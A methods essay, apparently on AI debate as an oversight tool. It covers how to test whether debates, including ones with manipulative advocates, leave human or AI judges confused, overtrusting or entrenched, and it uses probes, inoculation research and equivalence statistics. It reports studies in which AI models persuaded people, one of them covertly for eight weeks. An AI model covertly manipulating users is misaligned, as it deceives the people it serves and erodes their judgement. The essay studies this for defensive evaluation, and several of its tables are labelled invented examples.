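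Shu excluded a program once any model gave an unreadable answer, and most of the close votes were on excluded programs. Of the programs excluded in the first round of discussion, 31.1% had started with a 4–3 vote, compared with 3.7% of those that remained. One model was involved in 256 of the 277 exclusions. Leaving that model out of the panel gave a similar result, with unanimity rising from 55.4% to 95.3%. But we can't tell what discussion did to many of the hardest programs, where dissent was most useful.

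Forcing judges to agree can also make them less accurate. Carro and colleagues (October 2026) had panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 discuss a debate they had read. When the copies had to reach a consensus, accuracy fell from 49% to 44%. Human panels, which didn't have to reach a consensus, stayed at about 62–63% accuracy after discussion, but their average confidence rose from 66 to 71 out of 100.

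The same thing could happen to a single judge. Suppose a judge answers a question wrongly 60% of the time before a debate and every time afterwards. Repeat agreement rises from 52% to 100% while accuracy falls from 40% to zero. Greater consistency is therefore not evidence that a debate did no harm. On moral questions, where nobody can check accuracy, the experimenter should also look at control questions and how the judge responds to planted flaws.

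### Which answers changed

When the experimenter has an answer key, the direction of each change is more informative than the number of changes. Carro and colleagues collected 507 human judgments from five groups. The rise in accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6% comes from one group of 92 people, and the consultancy results from another group of 80. The published percentages give these counts.

| Format | Right at first | Of those, switched to wrong | Wrong at first | Of those, switched to right |
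|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 38 | 4 (11%) | 54 | 19 (35%) |
| Consultancy | 41 | 18 (44%) | 39 | 16 (41%) |

After consultancy, more than 40% of people changed their answer, but they abandoned right answers about as readily as wrong ones. The changes nearly cancelled out, so average accuracy moved by only 2.5 points. After debate, fewer people changed their answer, and those who did usually moved to the right one.

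The debate group's low starting point probably exaggerates its improvement. It started at 41.3% accuracy, while guessing would give 50% and the other four groups each started at about 51%. If that low start was partly bad luck, some of the gain would have appeared on a second attempt anyway. Two of the other groups also judged a debate on the same claim before they discussed it. Across all three groups, which had 324 people in total, accuracy rose from 48.5% to 58.6%. This 10-point gain is smaller than the debate group's 16 points but depends less on one unusual group.

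### A related question that nobody debated

A judge may learn which answer to give without changing the belief behind it. To test for this, Carro and colleagues had another group of people read a debate and then answer a different question on the same topic. In one example, the advocates argued whether US policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic flights or only supported early research. The judge then had to say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial supersonic flight or a test flight. Someone who had accepted that supersonic airliners existed should find the second question easier.

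Among 89 people, accuracy was 50.6% on the first question before the debate and 58.4% on a related question afterwards, almost the same as the 57.6% for people who answered the debated question again. Carro and colleagues conclude that the benefit carried over to the related question. The evidence for this is weak, because the 95% interval for the related question runs from 49% to 67%, which includes the accuracy expected from guessing. The difference between the two groups could also be about 13 to 15 points in either direction. The related questions may have been easier or harder than the debated ones, and asking a separate group both questions without a debate would measure that difference in difficulty.

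Carro and colleagues gave an AI judge, Claude Sonnet 4, a true or false background belief. Its answers to the debated questions shifted only slightly, and the shifts weren't statistically significant, but its answers to related questions shifted more.

| Background belief | Accuracy before the debate | Accuracy on the related question |
|---|---|---|
| True | 88.9% | 96.5% |
| False | 14.6% | 5.6% |
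| Both together | 51.8% | 51.0% |

Both shifts were significant before correction for multiple tests, and they again offset each other in the total. After deliberation, the judge's answers also fitted its background belief in about 95% of cases, up from 87%. A measure of coherence would have shown an improvement in both groups, even though the group with false beliefs was now wrong more often.

This may not be a general effect of debate on AI judges. Under the same kind of instructions, GPT-4o became 7 points more accurate overall on the debated questions, and Gemini 2.5 Pro became 10 points more accurate. The instructions told each model to answer from its assigned perspective but to change its mind if the arguments were strong enough, so Claude's shifts could partly reflect how it balanced the two demands. Experimenters who give judges background beliefs should report results separately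 for true and false beliefs, and include judges who receive no belief.

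## Testing whether the judge is easier to manipulate afterwards

A debate could also change how a judge responds to the next attempt at persuasion. The judge might become more willing to believe anyone who sounds confident, or so wary of advocates that good arguments no longer have much effect. Neither change necessarily shows up in the verdict on the debate, so the experimenter needs to test for them with a new question.

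### Probe messages that push both ways

After giving their verdict, each judge reads a new question and estimates the probability that a particular answer is correct. They then read a short persuasive text about the question, called a probe message, and estimate the probability again. Every judge who gets a given probe reads the same text. Half the probes argue for the true answer and half for a false one. The experimenter measures how far judges' estimates move toward the answer the probe argues for, and compares this shift with that of unexposed judges, who read neutral text instead of a debate.

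These invented results show the average movement in percentage points.

| Judges | Movement for true probes | Movement for false probes | Difference | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unexposed | 12 | 6 | 6 | 9 |
| Gullible after the debate | 18 | 18 | 0 | 18 |
| Sceptical of everything after the debate | 2 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Unexposed judges move twice as far for true probes as for false ones, while the other two groups no longer show that difference. But an experimenter who used only false probes would see the sceptics move 2 points and the unexposed judges 6, and might conclude that the sceptics had learned from the debate to resist manipulation.

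The mix of probes matters too. If a share $s$ of the messages are true, the average message moves a judge towards the truth by

$$sM_{\text{true}} - (1-s)M_{\text{false}},$$

where $M_{\text{true}}$ and $M_{\text{false}}$ are the two movements. With half the messages true, unexposed judges gain 3 points per message and the other groups gain nothing. If 80% are true, the gullible judges gain 10.8 points, which is more than the 8.4 that unexposed judges gain. If 80% are false, the sceptics lose only 1.2 points while unexposed judges lose 2.4. Either harmed group can therefore look better off than the unexposed one if the mix suits it.

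The difference between the two movements doesn't depend on the mix, but it can mislead in another way. If judges become a third as responsive to everything, their movement falls from 12 points to 4 for true probes and from 6 to 2 for false ones. The difference falls from 6 to 2, although they still move twice as far for true probes. The experimenter should therefore report both movements. Asking for a true-or-false verdict after each probe also lets the experimenter calculate d' and c.

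Many studies of persuasion measure only the average effect. In *A light-touch AI literacy intervention helps protect against AI political persuasion*, Orchinik and Rand (2026) had 3,208 Americans talk with an AI model that tried to change their political views. Some first read a short warning that such models can be instructed to persuade and may present information selectively. The warning reduced attitude change by 48% (95% interval: 37% to 60%).

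If a warning halved the unexposed judges' average movement from 9 points to 4.5, they might now move 9 points for true probes and 0 for false ones, which would be a great improvement. They might also move 6 and 3, or 4.5 and 4.5, which would mean they had stopped distinguishing between the two. Orchinik and Rand found no significant fall in people's general trust in generative AI, which suggests that the warning didn't make them suspicious of everything. But their study used contested political issues without true and false sides, and they say future work should look for ways to make people more discerning instead of more sceptical.

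### Writing the probes

Unexposed judges must be able to tell true probes from false ones, or the test cannot show that a debate weakened this ability. Suppose the question is whether a new bus lane shortened journeys, and the true answer is yes. The true probe is that journeys fell from 30 minutes to 24 after the lane opened. The false probe is that they still took 30 minutes, based on figures from a week when the lane was closed for repairs. A careful reader can spot this problem without knowing the answer. The two probes should have the same length and tone, and the experimenter should first check on other judges that the true one is more persuasive.

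A judge who is already 95% sure of the true answer can't move another 12 points towards it, so the questions should be ones on which most judges start near the middle. The experimenter should also choose the direction of each probe at random. Orchinik and Rand's AI instead argued against whatever view a person started with, unless that view was near the middle of the scale. People who give an extreme answer often give a milder one the next time anyway, so the raw change can overstate persuasion. The comparison between warned and unwarned people is still fair, because this affected both groups.

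If individual movements have a standard deviation of 25 points and each judge reads one probe, an experiment needs about 2,200 judges in total for an 80% chance of detecting that the difference in average movement between true and false probes has fallen from 6 points to 0. It needs about 540 judges if each reads two true and two false probes on separate questions. Detecting a doubling of average movement from 9 points to 18 takes only about 240 judges with one probe each. A small study is therefore much more likely to find that judges have become easier to move than that they have stopped telling good messages from bad ones.

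### Games that teach people to spot fake news

The best-studied parallel is inoculation research, which also exposes people to something first and tests their judgement later. The psychologist William McGuire developed inoculation theory in the 1960s, proposing that hearing weakened arguments against a view prepares someone to resist stronger ones. Recent versions try to protect people against misinformation in general. In the *Bad News* game, players spend about 15 minutes as creators of fake news, trying to gain followers with techniques such as impersonation, emotional language and conspiracy theories. *Go Viral!* is a five-minute version about COVID-19.

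Early studies found that players trusted fake news less afterwards. *Gamified Inoculation Interventions Do Not Improve Discrimination Between True and Fake News* (Modirrousta-Galian and Higham, 2023) reanalysed five of these studies to test whether players had become better at telling true from false, or just more suspicious. The table shows some of the results. Discrimination is the area under the curve (AUC) for telling true items from false ones, so guessing would score .5. The lean runs from −1 to 1, and a higher value means players were more ready to call everything false.

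| Game and experiment | People | Discrimination before / after | Lean before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Bad News*, online volunteers, 2019 | 13,564 | .88 / .91 | −.09 / .04 |
| *Bad News*, 2020 | 96 | .73 / .75 | .07 / .24 |
| *Tetris*, same 2020 experiment | 102 | .70 / .71 | .03 / .07 |
| *Go Viral!*, 2021 | 151 | .86 / .89 | .05 / .21 |
| *Tetris*, same 2021 experiment | 235 | .84 / .86 | .08 / .11 |

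The lean rose clearly after both inoculation games, while discrimination changed little. In the 2021 experiment, discrimination also improved after *Tetris*, which teaches nothing about news, so the later headlines may have been easier. The 2019 gain in discrimination is also doubtful, because the two true headlines came from widely reported events, while the researchers invented the three false ones. Players already rated the true headlines so highly that those ratings had little room to change.

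New experiments have mostly found the same pattern. *Mixed News about the Bad News Game* (Graham, Skov and colleagues, 2023) reports four replications by teams of undergraduates, with 353 participants. The replications used eight true posts, compared with three in earlier work. After the game, players were more suspicious but no better at telling true posts from false ones. Their belief in false posts fell by 0.58 standard deviations, and their belief in true posts fell by 0.51.

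A study in India had found a larger benefit, with discrimination rising by 0.45 standard deviations among 1,002 people. But everyone saw one set of headlines before the game and another afterwards, so the second set might have been easier. Seabrooke, Modirrousta-Galian and Higham (2025), in *Re-examining the bad news game*, gave the headlines to 150 Indian participants and swapped the two sets for half of them. Discrimination was .73 before the game and .72 after it. Yet people who saw the headlines in the original order didn't improve either, so easier headlines can't fully explain the earlier result. The sample was also too small to detect a very small benefit reliably.

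### The dispute over suspicion and discernment

Inoculation looks better in pooled studies. *Psychological Inoculation for Credibility Assessment, Sharing Intention, and Discernment of Misinformation* (Lu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) combined 42 studies of games, videos, graphics and courses. Across 12 of those studies, inoculation improved discernment, the gap between how credible people found true and false information, by 0.20 standard deviations. People also found true information slightly more credible, the opposite of what general suspicion would produce.

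Seabrooke and colleagues object that the gap between average ratings of true and false headlines can change when only suspicion has changed. Suppose people rate true headlines close to the top of a seven-point scale and false ones near the middle. Greater suspicion might lower ratings of the false headlines by one point and ratings of the near-certain true ones by only 0.2. The gap then widens by 0.8 points, although people are no better at telling which headlines are true. Seabrooke and colleagues also point out that in the studies covered by both pooled analyses, inoculation mostly reduced the credibility of true news.

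*A Signal Detection Theory Meta-Analysis of Psychological Inoculation Against Misinformation* (Simchon, Zipori and colleagues, 2025) reanalysed 33 experiments with 37,025 participants, scoring discrimination separately from response bias. Games and videos both improved discrimination without making people more suspicious overall.

The strongest evidence for inoculation comes from 33 similar experiments, but all the data came from the research group that promotes it. In *Helping people spot misinformation*, Stafford argues that these experiments shouldn't count 33 times as much as one contrary result, since they may share a flaw. For example, if all the false items had unusually obvious signs of being false, people could learn to spot those signs without getting better at judging real news. Stafford still became more confident that inoculation works, but notes that an independent experiment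 found that it made people more sceptical without making them better at telling true from false.

The disagreement probably won't end until independent groups test the same programmes with many new headlines of matched difficulty. Several of the original studies used only two or three true items, too few to show whether people have become unfairly suspicious. An experiment on debate would have the same problem if nearly all its probes were false.

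### Misleading messages about climate change

Exposure to misleading messages can make people worse at telling true claims from false ones. In *Psychological inoculation strategies to fight climate disinformation across 12 countries* (2023), Spampatti, Hahnel and colleagues showed some participants 20 real posts attacking climate science or climate policy, while a control group saw none. Everyone then judged 20 statements about climate change, half of them true. People who had seen the posts got slightly fewer right (95% interval 0.10 to 0.52 fewer). The experiment had 6,816 participants across all groups.

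The apparent degradation may have another explanation, because the test statements were about the same subject as the posts. One post said that wind and solar power cost far more than other electricity, and one of the false test statements called renewable energy costly and inefficient. People may have believed what they had just read without becoming easier to mislead about other things. Test statements on an unrelated subject would help distinguish the two explanations.

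Other groups read one of six inoculation messages before the posts. Only one message improved test scores. It told people to ask themselves how accurately each claim described the state of climate science, and those who read it got 0.36 more statements right than people who saw the posts without any inoculation. None of the six made people noticeably more likely to call statements false, so an inoculation can protect people without making them generally suspicious. An unplanned analysis found that the improvement was limited to false statements that opposed climate action.

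In another unplanned analysis, the first post lowered enthusiasm for climate action among people who had read no inoculation, but not among those who had read one. After all 20 posts, the planned analysis found little or no protection. This suggests that the number of messages matters, so an experimenter who used a single probe could miss a weakness that appears only under repeated persuasion.

### Conflicting advice and unrelated messages

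Research on health news comes closer to a debate, because people first receive messages that conflict with each other. Nagler, Vogel and colleagues (2021), in *Effects of Prior Exposure to Conflicting Health Information*, tested whether this affects how people respond to later messages about unrelated health topics. According to the University of Minnesota, people who had seen conflicting information were more resistant to advertisements for widely recommended behaviours and thought less of those behaviours. The effect seemed to work largely through backlash, a negative feeling towards health advice and research in general.

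The advertisements all gave sound advice, so the experiment corresponds to using only true probes. We know that people became harder to persuade of good advice, but not whether they also became harder to persuade of bad advice. If their resistance to both rose equally, they became generally sceptical, but if it rose only for good advice, the harm was worse.

Conflicting health messages don't consistently make people less willing to follow later advice. In *Cascade of confusion*, a 2023 dissertation, Jesch asked 200 US adults to read about the benefits of e-cigarettes, the risks, both or neither. Those who read only about the risks were less confused than the others. In a later experiment with 700 people, conflicting messages caused more confusion and backlash than neutral ones, but only marginally lowered people's intentions to follow new health advice. Across the dissertation and earlier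 studies, confusion and backlash were fairly common, but effects on intentions were inconsistent and sometimes positive.

Tiredness is another possible explanation. According to BPS Research Digest (2022), conflicting health information can tire people out and dull their responses. An older theory is that self-control draws on a limited mental resource, so using it on one task leaves less for the next. But two large replications, each involving more than 20 laboratories, found effects close to zero. If judges are easier to persuade after a debate, experimenters shouldn't assume that the debate used up some mental resource.

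Control questions on unrelated reasoning can help check whether judges are tired, and so can giving them a rest. Judges who have learned to distrust advocates may answer those questions as well as ever and still ignore a good argument.

### A changed opinion is not susceptibility

The largest recent experiment on repeated AI persuasion measured changes in opinion, not whether people became easier to manipulate. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot to use for eight weeks. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the person's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. The other two groups had an ordinary chatbot, and one of these also had a single openly persuasive conversation at the end. The covert persuasion moved opinions by 0.034 standard deviations and the open conversation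 moved them by 0.36, equivalent to 1 and 21 percentage points on a yes-or-no question about the policy.

The result is reassuring about covert persuasion, but it doesn't show whether people became easier or harder to persuade. Someone could keep the same opinion for eight weeks and still grow used to trusting the chatbot, while someone who changed their mind after the open conversation might judge the next argument as well as before. The researchers could have tested this by giving all three groups true and false probes on a new topic in the final week. If the covert group shifted more than the ordinary group on false probes but not on true ones, the chatbot would have harmed the covert group's judgement, even though their opinions on the original topic had barely moved.

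### Delay and recovery

An effect that disappears within an hour matters less than one that lasts for months, so the experimenter should probe some judges immediately and others after a day, a week or a month. Each judge should be probed at only one of these times, since the probes could make people more wary. Unexposed judges should be probed after the same delays. The experimenter should also check that similar shares of each group return, because the judges who were most put off by a debate may be the least willing to come back.

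Opinion changes often fade. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, the effect of AI persuasion fell from 12.9 percentage points immediately after the conversation to 1.9 at a follow-up in September 2026. Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025) reports that in other experiments, about half of the effect in Britain and a third in the United States remained after a month. These figures don't measure how quickly susceptibility fades. A person might forget an argument about tax within weeks but keep a new habit of trusting anyone who quotes statistics.

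### Debriefing people who may be worse off

Researchers who deliberately manipulate people have a duty to undo the harm, and this is difficult if the harm is a general vulnerability to manipulation instead of one false belief. *Debriefing works* followed up people who had read invented news stories and then learned that the stories were false. A week later, those who had read a story about coffee were slightly less likely than people who had never seen it to plan to drink more coffee. The other three stories had no significant effect on people's plans. This is good evidence that the stories did no lasting harm to those plans. But the study compared debriefed people with people who hadn't seen the story, so we can't tell how much the debriefing contributed. It also doesn't show how either group would respond to new fake news.

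A debriefing that only tells judges they were manipulated might turn them into the blanket sceptics of the invented example. A better debriefing would explain which claims were false and how a careful reader could have known, then let judges practise on a mixture of sound and misleading messages with feedback. Seabrooke and colleagues cite work in which feedback exercises after the *Bad News* game improved discrimination, although the effect was very small. Because such a debriefing may not work, the experimenter can give a final set of probes to check.

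Delayed probes conflict with prompt debriefing, because a full explanation on the first day would change the results a month later. One compromise is to correct false claims immediately and explain the manipulation after the last probe. Long delays are easier to justify if a short pilot has found only small effects and the debates and probes avoid subjects such as medicine, where a bad decision in the meantime could hurt someone. Judges should know before they agree to take part that some of what they read may be misleading. Every group needs the same wording for this warning, because even a brief one can halve persuasion.

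### AI judges

If an AI judge's weights (the numbers it learned in training) stay fixed, a debate can affect its later answers only through its context (the text it is working from) or through notes that the software saves for later sessions. The judge therefore doesn't recover with time in the way a person might. The experimenter can find the source of an effect by presenting the same probes in the debate's context, in a new session with the saved notes, and in a new session without them.

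| Where the AI judge reads the probes | Movement for true probes minus movement for false probes |
|---|---|
| Fresh context | 6 |
| Same context, after neutral text | 4 |
| Same context, after the debate | 1 |
| Fresh context, with notes saved from the debate | 3 |

Here the debate removed 5 of the 6 points. Neutral text of the same length removed 2, so the arguments account for the other 3. The saved notes carried some of the harm into a new session, perhaps because the judge had recorded a bad rule, such as trusting whichever side gives more figures. To confirm this, the experimenter would also test notes saved after neutral text, since any notes might distract the judge.

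As with control questions, each probe should go to a separate copy of the context. Many systems shorten long conversations by replacing earlier parts with a summary. The summary might leave out a misleading anecdote, or keep the anecdote's conclusion but drop the detail that showed it was wrong. The experimenter should therefore test the judge with the same summarising software it will use when deployed.

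Starting a fresh context without the notes should fully restore the judge. But if the developer trains the model on its own debates and verdicts, the effect could enter the weights, where a fresh context would not remove it. The experimenter would then have to treat the retrained model as a new judge and compare it with a copy trained on the same amount of other material.

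## Deciding whether two advocates did more harm than one

An experiment that uses these measures produces many scores for each group of judges, and two mistakes are common in interpreting them. One is to treat a lean that isn't statistically significant as no lean. The other is to report compounding, or its absence, when the answer depends on the scale used.

### Showing that a lean is small

Suppose judges hear two manipulative advocates and give 208 of 400 verdicts (52%) to side A. This isn't significantly different from 50% (p = .42), but an experiment too small to detect a real lean toward one side could easily give the same result. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect’s absence in psychology*, examined 599 psychology articles and estimate that 76% to 85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding misread it as showing no effect.

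Equivalence testing can show that a lean is too small to matter. The experimenter decides in advance how large a lean would matter, then tests whether the data rule out leans of that size in both directions. Lakens (2017), in *Equivalence Tests*, explains the usual method, which uses two one-sided tests. In this example the standard error is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.52\times0.48}{400}},$$

or 2.5 percentage points. If a lean of 10 points matters, the bounds are 40% and 60%. The result is 4.8 standard errors above 40% and 3.2 below 60%. Both distances exceed 1.645, the cut-off for a one-sided test at the 5% level, so the data rule out a lean of 10 points. If a lean of 5 points matters, the bounds are 45% and 55%. The result is only 1.2 standard errors below 55%, so the data don't rule out a lean of that size.

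A 90% confidence interval gives the same answer, because it leaves 5% on each side. Here it runs from about 48% to 56%, which is inside 40–60% but not inside 45–55%. If the judges have no lean, an experimenter needs about 860 independent verdicts for an 80% chance of ruling out a lean of 5 points, and about 215 to rule out a lean of 10 points with the same chance.

The experimenter may also want to show that an effect is large enough to matter. Isager and Fitzgerald (2024), in *Three-Sided Testing to Establish Practical Significance*, test for both possibilities. If the 90% interval lies inside the bounds, the effect is too small to matter. If the 95% interval lies entirely beyond one bound, the effect is large enough to matter. Otherwise the result is inconclusive. For example, if a fall in d' matters when it is at least 0.3, an observed fall of 0.4 with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.7 is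 statistically significant, but the true fall could still be too small to matter.

Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026), in *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, advise researchers to state their bounds prominently and justify them. For example, if debate normally raises accuracy by 10 points, a loss of 2 might be acceptable, but a loss of 8 would remove most of the benefit. Lakens suggests researchers with no better basis for a bound use the smallest effect their study could reliably detect. That is risky when the aim is to show judges are unharmed, because smaller studies would have wider bounds.

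This test is still needed when the p-value is high. Liu and colleagues tested whether their four kinds of manipulation had equal effects and got p = .956, but they rightly called the result inconclusive. Carro and colleagues were less justified in concluding that debate's benefit carried over to related questions, because their data don't rule out a difference of 10 points in either direction.

### Comparing two advocates with one

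"Did two manipulative advocates do more harm than one?" can mean two things. The simpler meaning is whether judges did worse after hearing both advocates than after hearing either one alone. To test this, the experimenter compares the group that heard both with the group that heard only advocate A and with the group that heard only advocate B. The answer is yes only if the group that heard both did worse than each of the others.

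Compounding is a stronger claim, that the harm from both exceeds the sum of their separate harms. Let $Y_0$ be the score with no manipulative advocate, $Y_A$ and $Y_B$ the scores with one, and $Y_{AB}$ the score with both. If a higher score is better, the interaction contrast is

$$K = (Y_0-Y_{AB}) - (Y_0-Y_A) - (Y_0-Y_B) = Y_A+Y_B-Y_0-Y_{AB}.$$

$K$ is positive when the harms compound, zero when they add up exactly, and negative when the harm from both advocates together is less than the sum of their separate harms.

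The sign of $K$ can depend on the scale. In the model of cancelling advocates, suppose the judge starts with a noise variance of 1 and each manipulative advocate adds 1 more. The table shows the results on several scales, with losses calculated before rounding. The last two columns show increases instead of losses for 1/d'², because a higher number is worse on that scale.

| Scale | Neither | A only | B only | Both | Sum of separate harms | Actual harm from both |
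|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| d' | 2.00 | 1.41 | 1.41 | 1.15 | 1.17 | 0.85 |
| 1/d'² | .25 | .50 | .50 | .75 | .50 | .50 |
| Accuracy, moderately hard questions | 84.1% | 76.0% | 76.0% | 71.8% | 16.2 points | 12.3 points |
| Accuracy, easy questions | 99.9% | 98.3% | 98.3% | 95.8% | 3.1 points | 4.0 points |

The harm is less than additive in d' but exactly additive in 1/d'², which is proportional to the noise variance. The first advocate doubles the variance from 1 to 2, but the second raises it only by half, from 2 to 3, and so lowers d' less. If harm is measured by accuracy, whether it looks more or less than additive depends on how hard the questions are. On easy questions, where the truth signal is three times as strong, the judge makes few mistakes with one advocate's noise but not with both. An experimenter who used only easy questions would conclude that the harms compound, even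 though the two advocates' noise is additive.

Loftus (1978) raised this problem for memory research in *On interpretation of interactions*. Psychologists measure the share of words people recall to estimate how much information they have stored, but nobody knows the exact curve connecting the two. Assuming a different curve can remove or reverse an interaction.

The right scale depends on the decision. *Precise Answers to Vague Questions* (Rohrer and Arslan, 2021) gives an invented example of a company that tests whether mentoring stops employees from quitting. Mentoring cuts quitting from 4.5% to 1.1% among remote workers and from 46.0% to 32.1% among on-site workers. It prevents more resignations on site (13.9 percentage points against 3.4), but the relative reduction is larger among remote workers (76% against 30%). A company that wants to keep as many people as possible this year should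 mentor the on-site workers.

Accuracy is the natural scale for predicting how many extra wrong verdicts people will get from a debate, provided the test questions are as hard as the real ones. 1/d'² is better for learning whether each advocate worsens the confusion the other causes. The experimenter should choose a scale before seeing the data and report results on the other scales too. The choice of regression model also sets a scale. The interaction term measures compounding in percentage points in an ordinary linear model of right and wrong answers, and in log-odds in a logistic model.

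*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports a contrast of this kind. A larger judge reduced debate's lead over consultancy by .107 in macro-F1, and simpler instructions reduced it by .067. Making both changes reduced the lead by .121, less than the .174 sum of the separate reductions. The researchers conclude that the effects of the two changes overlap instead of adding, though this might not hold on a scale other than macro-F1.

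### Conclusions that hold on any scale

If judges do worse with two manipulative advocates than with either alone, that finding holds on d', 1/d'² and any other scale that ranks the groups the same way. Switching between these scales can change the size of the differences between groups, but not which group did worse.

Compounding holds on every such scale only in special cases. Rearranging the contrast gives

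$$K = (Y_A-Y_0)+(Y_B-Y_{AB}).$$

Suppose A's manipulation raises d' from 2.00 to 2.05 when B argues plainly, but lowers it from 1.60 to 1.20 when B manipulates too. Both brackets are positive, and they stay positive under any rescaling that preserves the order of the d' values. Researchers call this a crossover interaction, because the direction of A's effect depends on what B does. If A's manipulation lowers d' in both cases, one bracket is negative, and such a rescaling can change the sign of $K$.

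Experiments with four groups estimate the average effect of each advocate and the interaction between the two. According to *Buy three but get only two* (Garcia-Marques, Garcia-Marques and Brauer, 2014), the smallest of these three effects is always uninterpretable. If the interaction is smaller than both average effects, the scores don't cross.

Crossovers are rare in practice. In *On the interpretation of removable interactions*, Wagenmakers, Krypotos and colleagues (2011) classified 66 significant interactions from one year of a psychology journal, and only four clearly crossed. Many others depended on one factor having no effect in one condition. The equivalent here would be that A's manipulation does exactly no harm when B argues plainly. No experiment can prove that, because equivalence testing can only show that any harm is small.

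Larger designs can rule out additive harm even without a crossover. Suppose each advocate can use no manipulation, mild manipulation or heavy manipulation. If the harms add on some scale, the following must hold:

- Mild manipulation by A alone does more harm than mild manipulation by B alone.
- Heavy manipulation by A with mild by B does more harm than mild by A with heavy by B.
- Therefore, heavy manipulation by A alone does more harm than heavy manipulation by B alone.

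If the experimenter finds the first two results but not the third, the harms don't add on any scale. This test needs nine groups instead of four, and sampling error can change the order of close scores. *The monotonic linear model* (Dunn and Anderson, 2024) gives a statistical test of whether a change of scale could remove an interaction.

### Patterns across the scores

Different kinds of harm should affect the scores differently. These are the expected results for five simplified cases, each compared with judges who heard no debate.

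| Judge's state | d' | Readiness to say "true" | Movement for true and false probes | Repeat agreement | Unrelated reasoning | Easily mistaken for |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confusion | Falls | No change | Closer together | Falls | No change | Fatigue, if there are no unrelated questions |
| Blanket scepticism | No change | Falls | Both shrink | No change | No change | Entrenchment, if there are only probes |
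| Overtrust | No change | Rises | Both grow | No change | No change | A habit of answering "true", if there are no probes |
| Entrenchment | Splits by starting belief | Splits by starting belief | Both shrink | Rises | No change | No effect, if there are only averages |
| Plain fatigue | Falls | No change | Closer together | Falls | Falls | Confusion that has spread to other subjects |

The gap between strong and weak arguments ($R$) can shrink in all five cases, so a smaller gap indicates a problem but not which one. No score in the table separates fatigue from confusion that has spread to other subjects. The neutral-text control can help separate them, but not if following an argument is more tiring than reading neutral text.

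Averaging can hide entrenchment, as it did when Carro and colleagues gave copies of Claude Sonnet 4 true or false background beliefs. These are the results for panels of three copies.

| Stage | Accuracy with true beliefs | Accuracy with false beliefs | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the debate | 91.2% | 10.9% | 51.1% |
| After the debate | 97.1% | 3.9% | 50.5% |
| After panel discussion | 84.7% | 15.3% | 50.0% |

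The average moved by about one point over the whole experiment. But the debate widened the gap between the two groups, and the discussion then made it smaller than it had been at the start. Consultancy also narrowed the gap in a separate test, where accuracy fell from 92% to 75% for true beliefs and rose from 11% to 21% for false ones.

If the experimenter doesn't know which judges to compare, unusually wide variation in judges' scores in one condition can reveal that some judges improved while others got worse. Testing whether harm depends on a continuous trait, such as reading ability, requires more care, because *Interacting With Curves* warns that in realistic situations, fitting only straight-line effects can produce a false interaction 100% of the time.

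### Testing several scores

If an experimenter tests six independent scores at the 5% level and none has really changed, there is still a 26% chance that at least one will appear to have. The Holm correction keeps that chance at or below 5%. With six tests, the smallest p-value must be below .05/6, the next below .05/5, and so on until one fails. Liu and colleagues applied it to their four manipulations, and the p-value for verbosity rose from .052 to .209.

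The correction also makes real effects harder to detect. In one experiment by Carro and colleagues, accuracy rose from 52.0% to 63.0% after people read a debate, but the corrected p-value was .118. The gain was not statistically significant after correction, but that is not evidence that debate had no effect.

To claim that a debate did no meaningful harm, researchers must show that every score passes its equivalence test. They don't need to correct for multiple tests, because if one score has really fallen by an important amount, they will wrongly claim no meaningful harm only if that score's own test misses the fall, which happens at most 5% of the time. But passing every test is hard. If six independent tests each have an 80% chance of passing when judges are unharmed, all six pass only 26% of the time.

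Preregistration means recording the plan publicly before collecting data. The plan should name the main score, the scale for compounding, the bounds, the rules for excluding judges, and any groups to report separately. Liu and colleagues preregistered their study and listed where they departed from the plan.

The plan should also specify a model. For true-or-false claims, the experimenter can extend the regression that estimates each judge's d' and c, so that it also allows for differences between questions:

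$$P(\text{judge } j \text{ says "true" to claim } i)=\Phi\big(a_j+b_i+(d_g+e_j)\,t_i\big),$$

where $t_i$ is again +½ for a true claim and −½ for a false one. The term $a_j$ is the judge's readiness to say "true", $b_i$ is how plausible the claim sounds, $e_j$ is the judge's skill relative to others, and $d_g$ is the average d' in experimental group $g$. The experimenter can then calculate compounding on any scale from the four values of $d_g$. If the conclusions are to cover new questions, the model should also let manipulation do more harm on some questions than on others. The main model used by Liu and colleagues has no term for the story, so it can't show such variation.

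### An invented experiment from counts to conclusions

Suppose 800 people each hear one debate, with 200 in each of the four groups. They give a verdict, then judge five true and five false claims that are from the same field but were not argued about in the debate. Each group therefore makes 1,000 judgments of true claims and 1,000 of false ones.

| Who manipulates | True claims called true | False claims called true | d' | 1/d'² |
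|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither side | 846 | 164 | 2.00 | .25 |
| A only | 764 | 241 | 1.42 | .49 |
| B only | 755 | 239 | 1.40 | .51 |
| Both sides | 689 | 306 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

For the last group, $z(0.689) = 0.49$ and $z(0.306) = -0.51$, so d' is 1.00. Answers from the same judge have a correlation of .1, which multiplies the variance of each estimate by 1.4. The standard error of d' is then .080 with no manipulation and .069 with both advocates manipulating. These figures leave out variation between questions to keep the arithmetic short, but a full model would include it.

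Under the preregistered plan, the smallest fall in d' that matters is .30. The three questions about harm are tested in a fixed order, and each result counts only if the answer to the previous question was yes, so they need no Holm correction. Compounding is measured in 1/d'² and matters if it is at least .25, about what one advocate added in a pilot.

| Question | Estimate | Interval | Conclusion |
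|---|---|---|---|
| Did two manipulative advocates lower d'? | Fall of 1.00 | .79 to 1.20 (95%) | Yes, by enough to matter |
| Did two do more harm than either alone? | .42 worse than A only, .40 worse than B only | .22 to .62 and .20 to .60 (95%) | Yes |
| Did the harm compound? | .25 | −.06 to .56 (95%), −.01 to .51 (90%) | Undecided |

Other results help explain the fall. With both advocates manipulating, side A won 104 of 200 verdicts. The 90% interval is 46% to 58%, which rules out the 10-point lean that counts as important under the plan.

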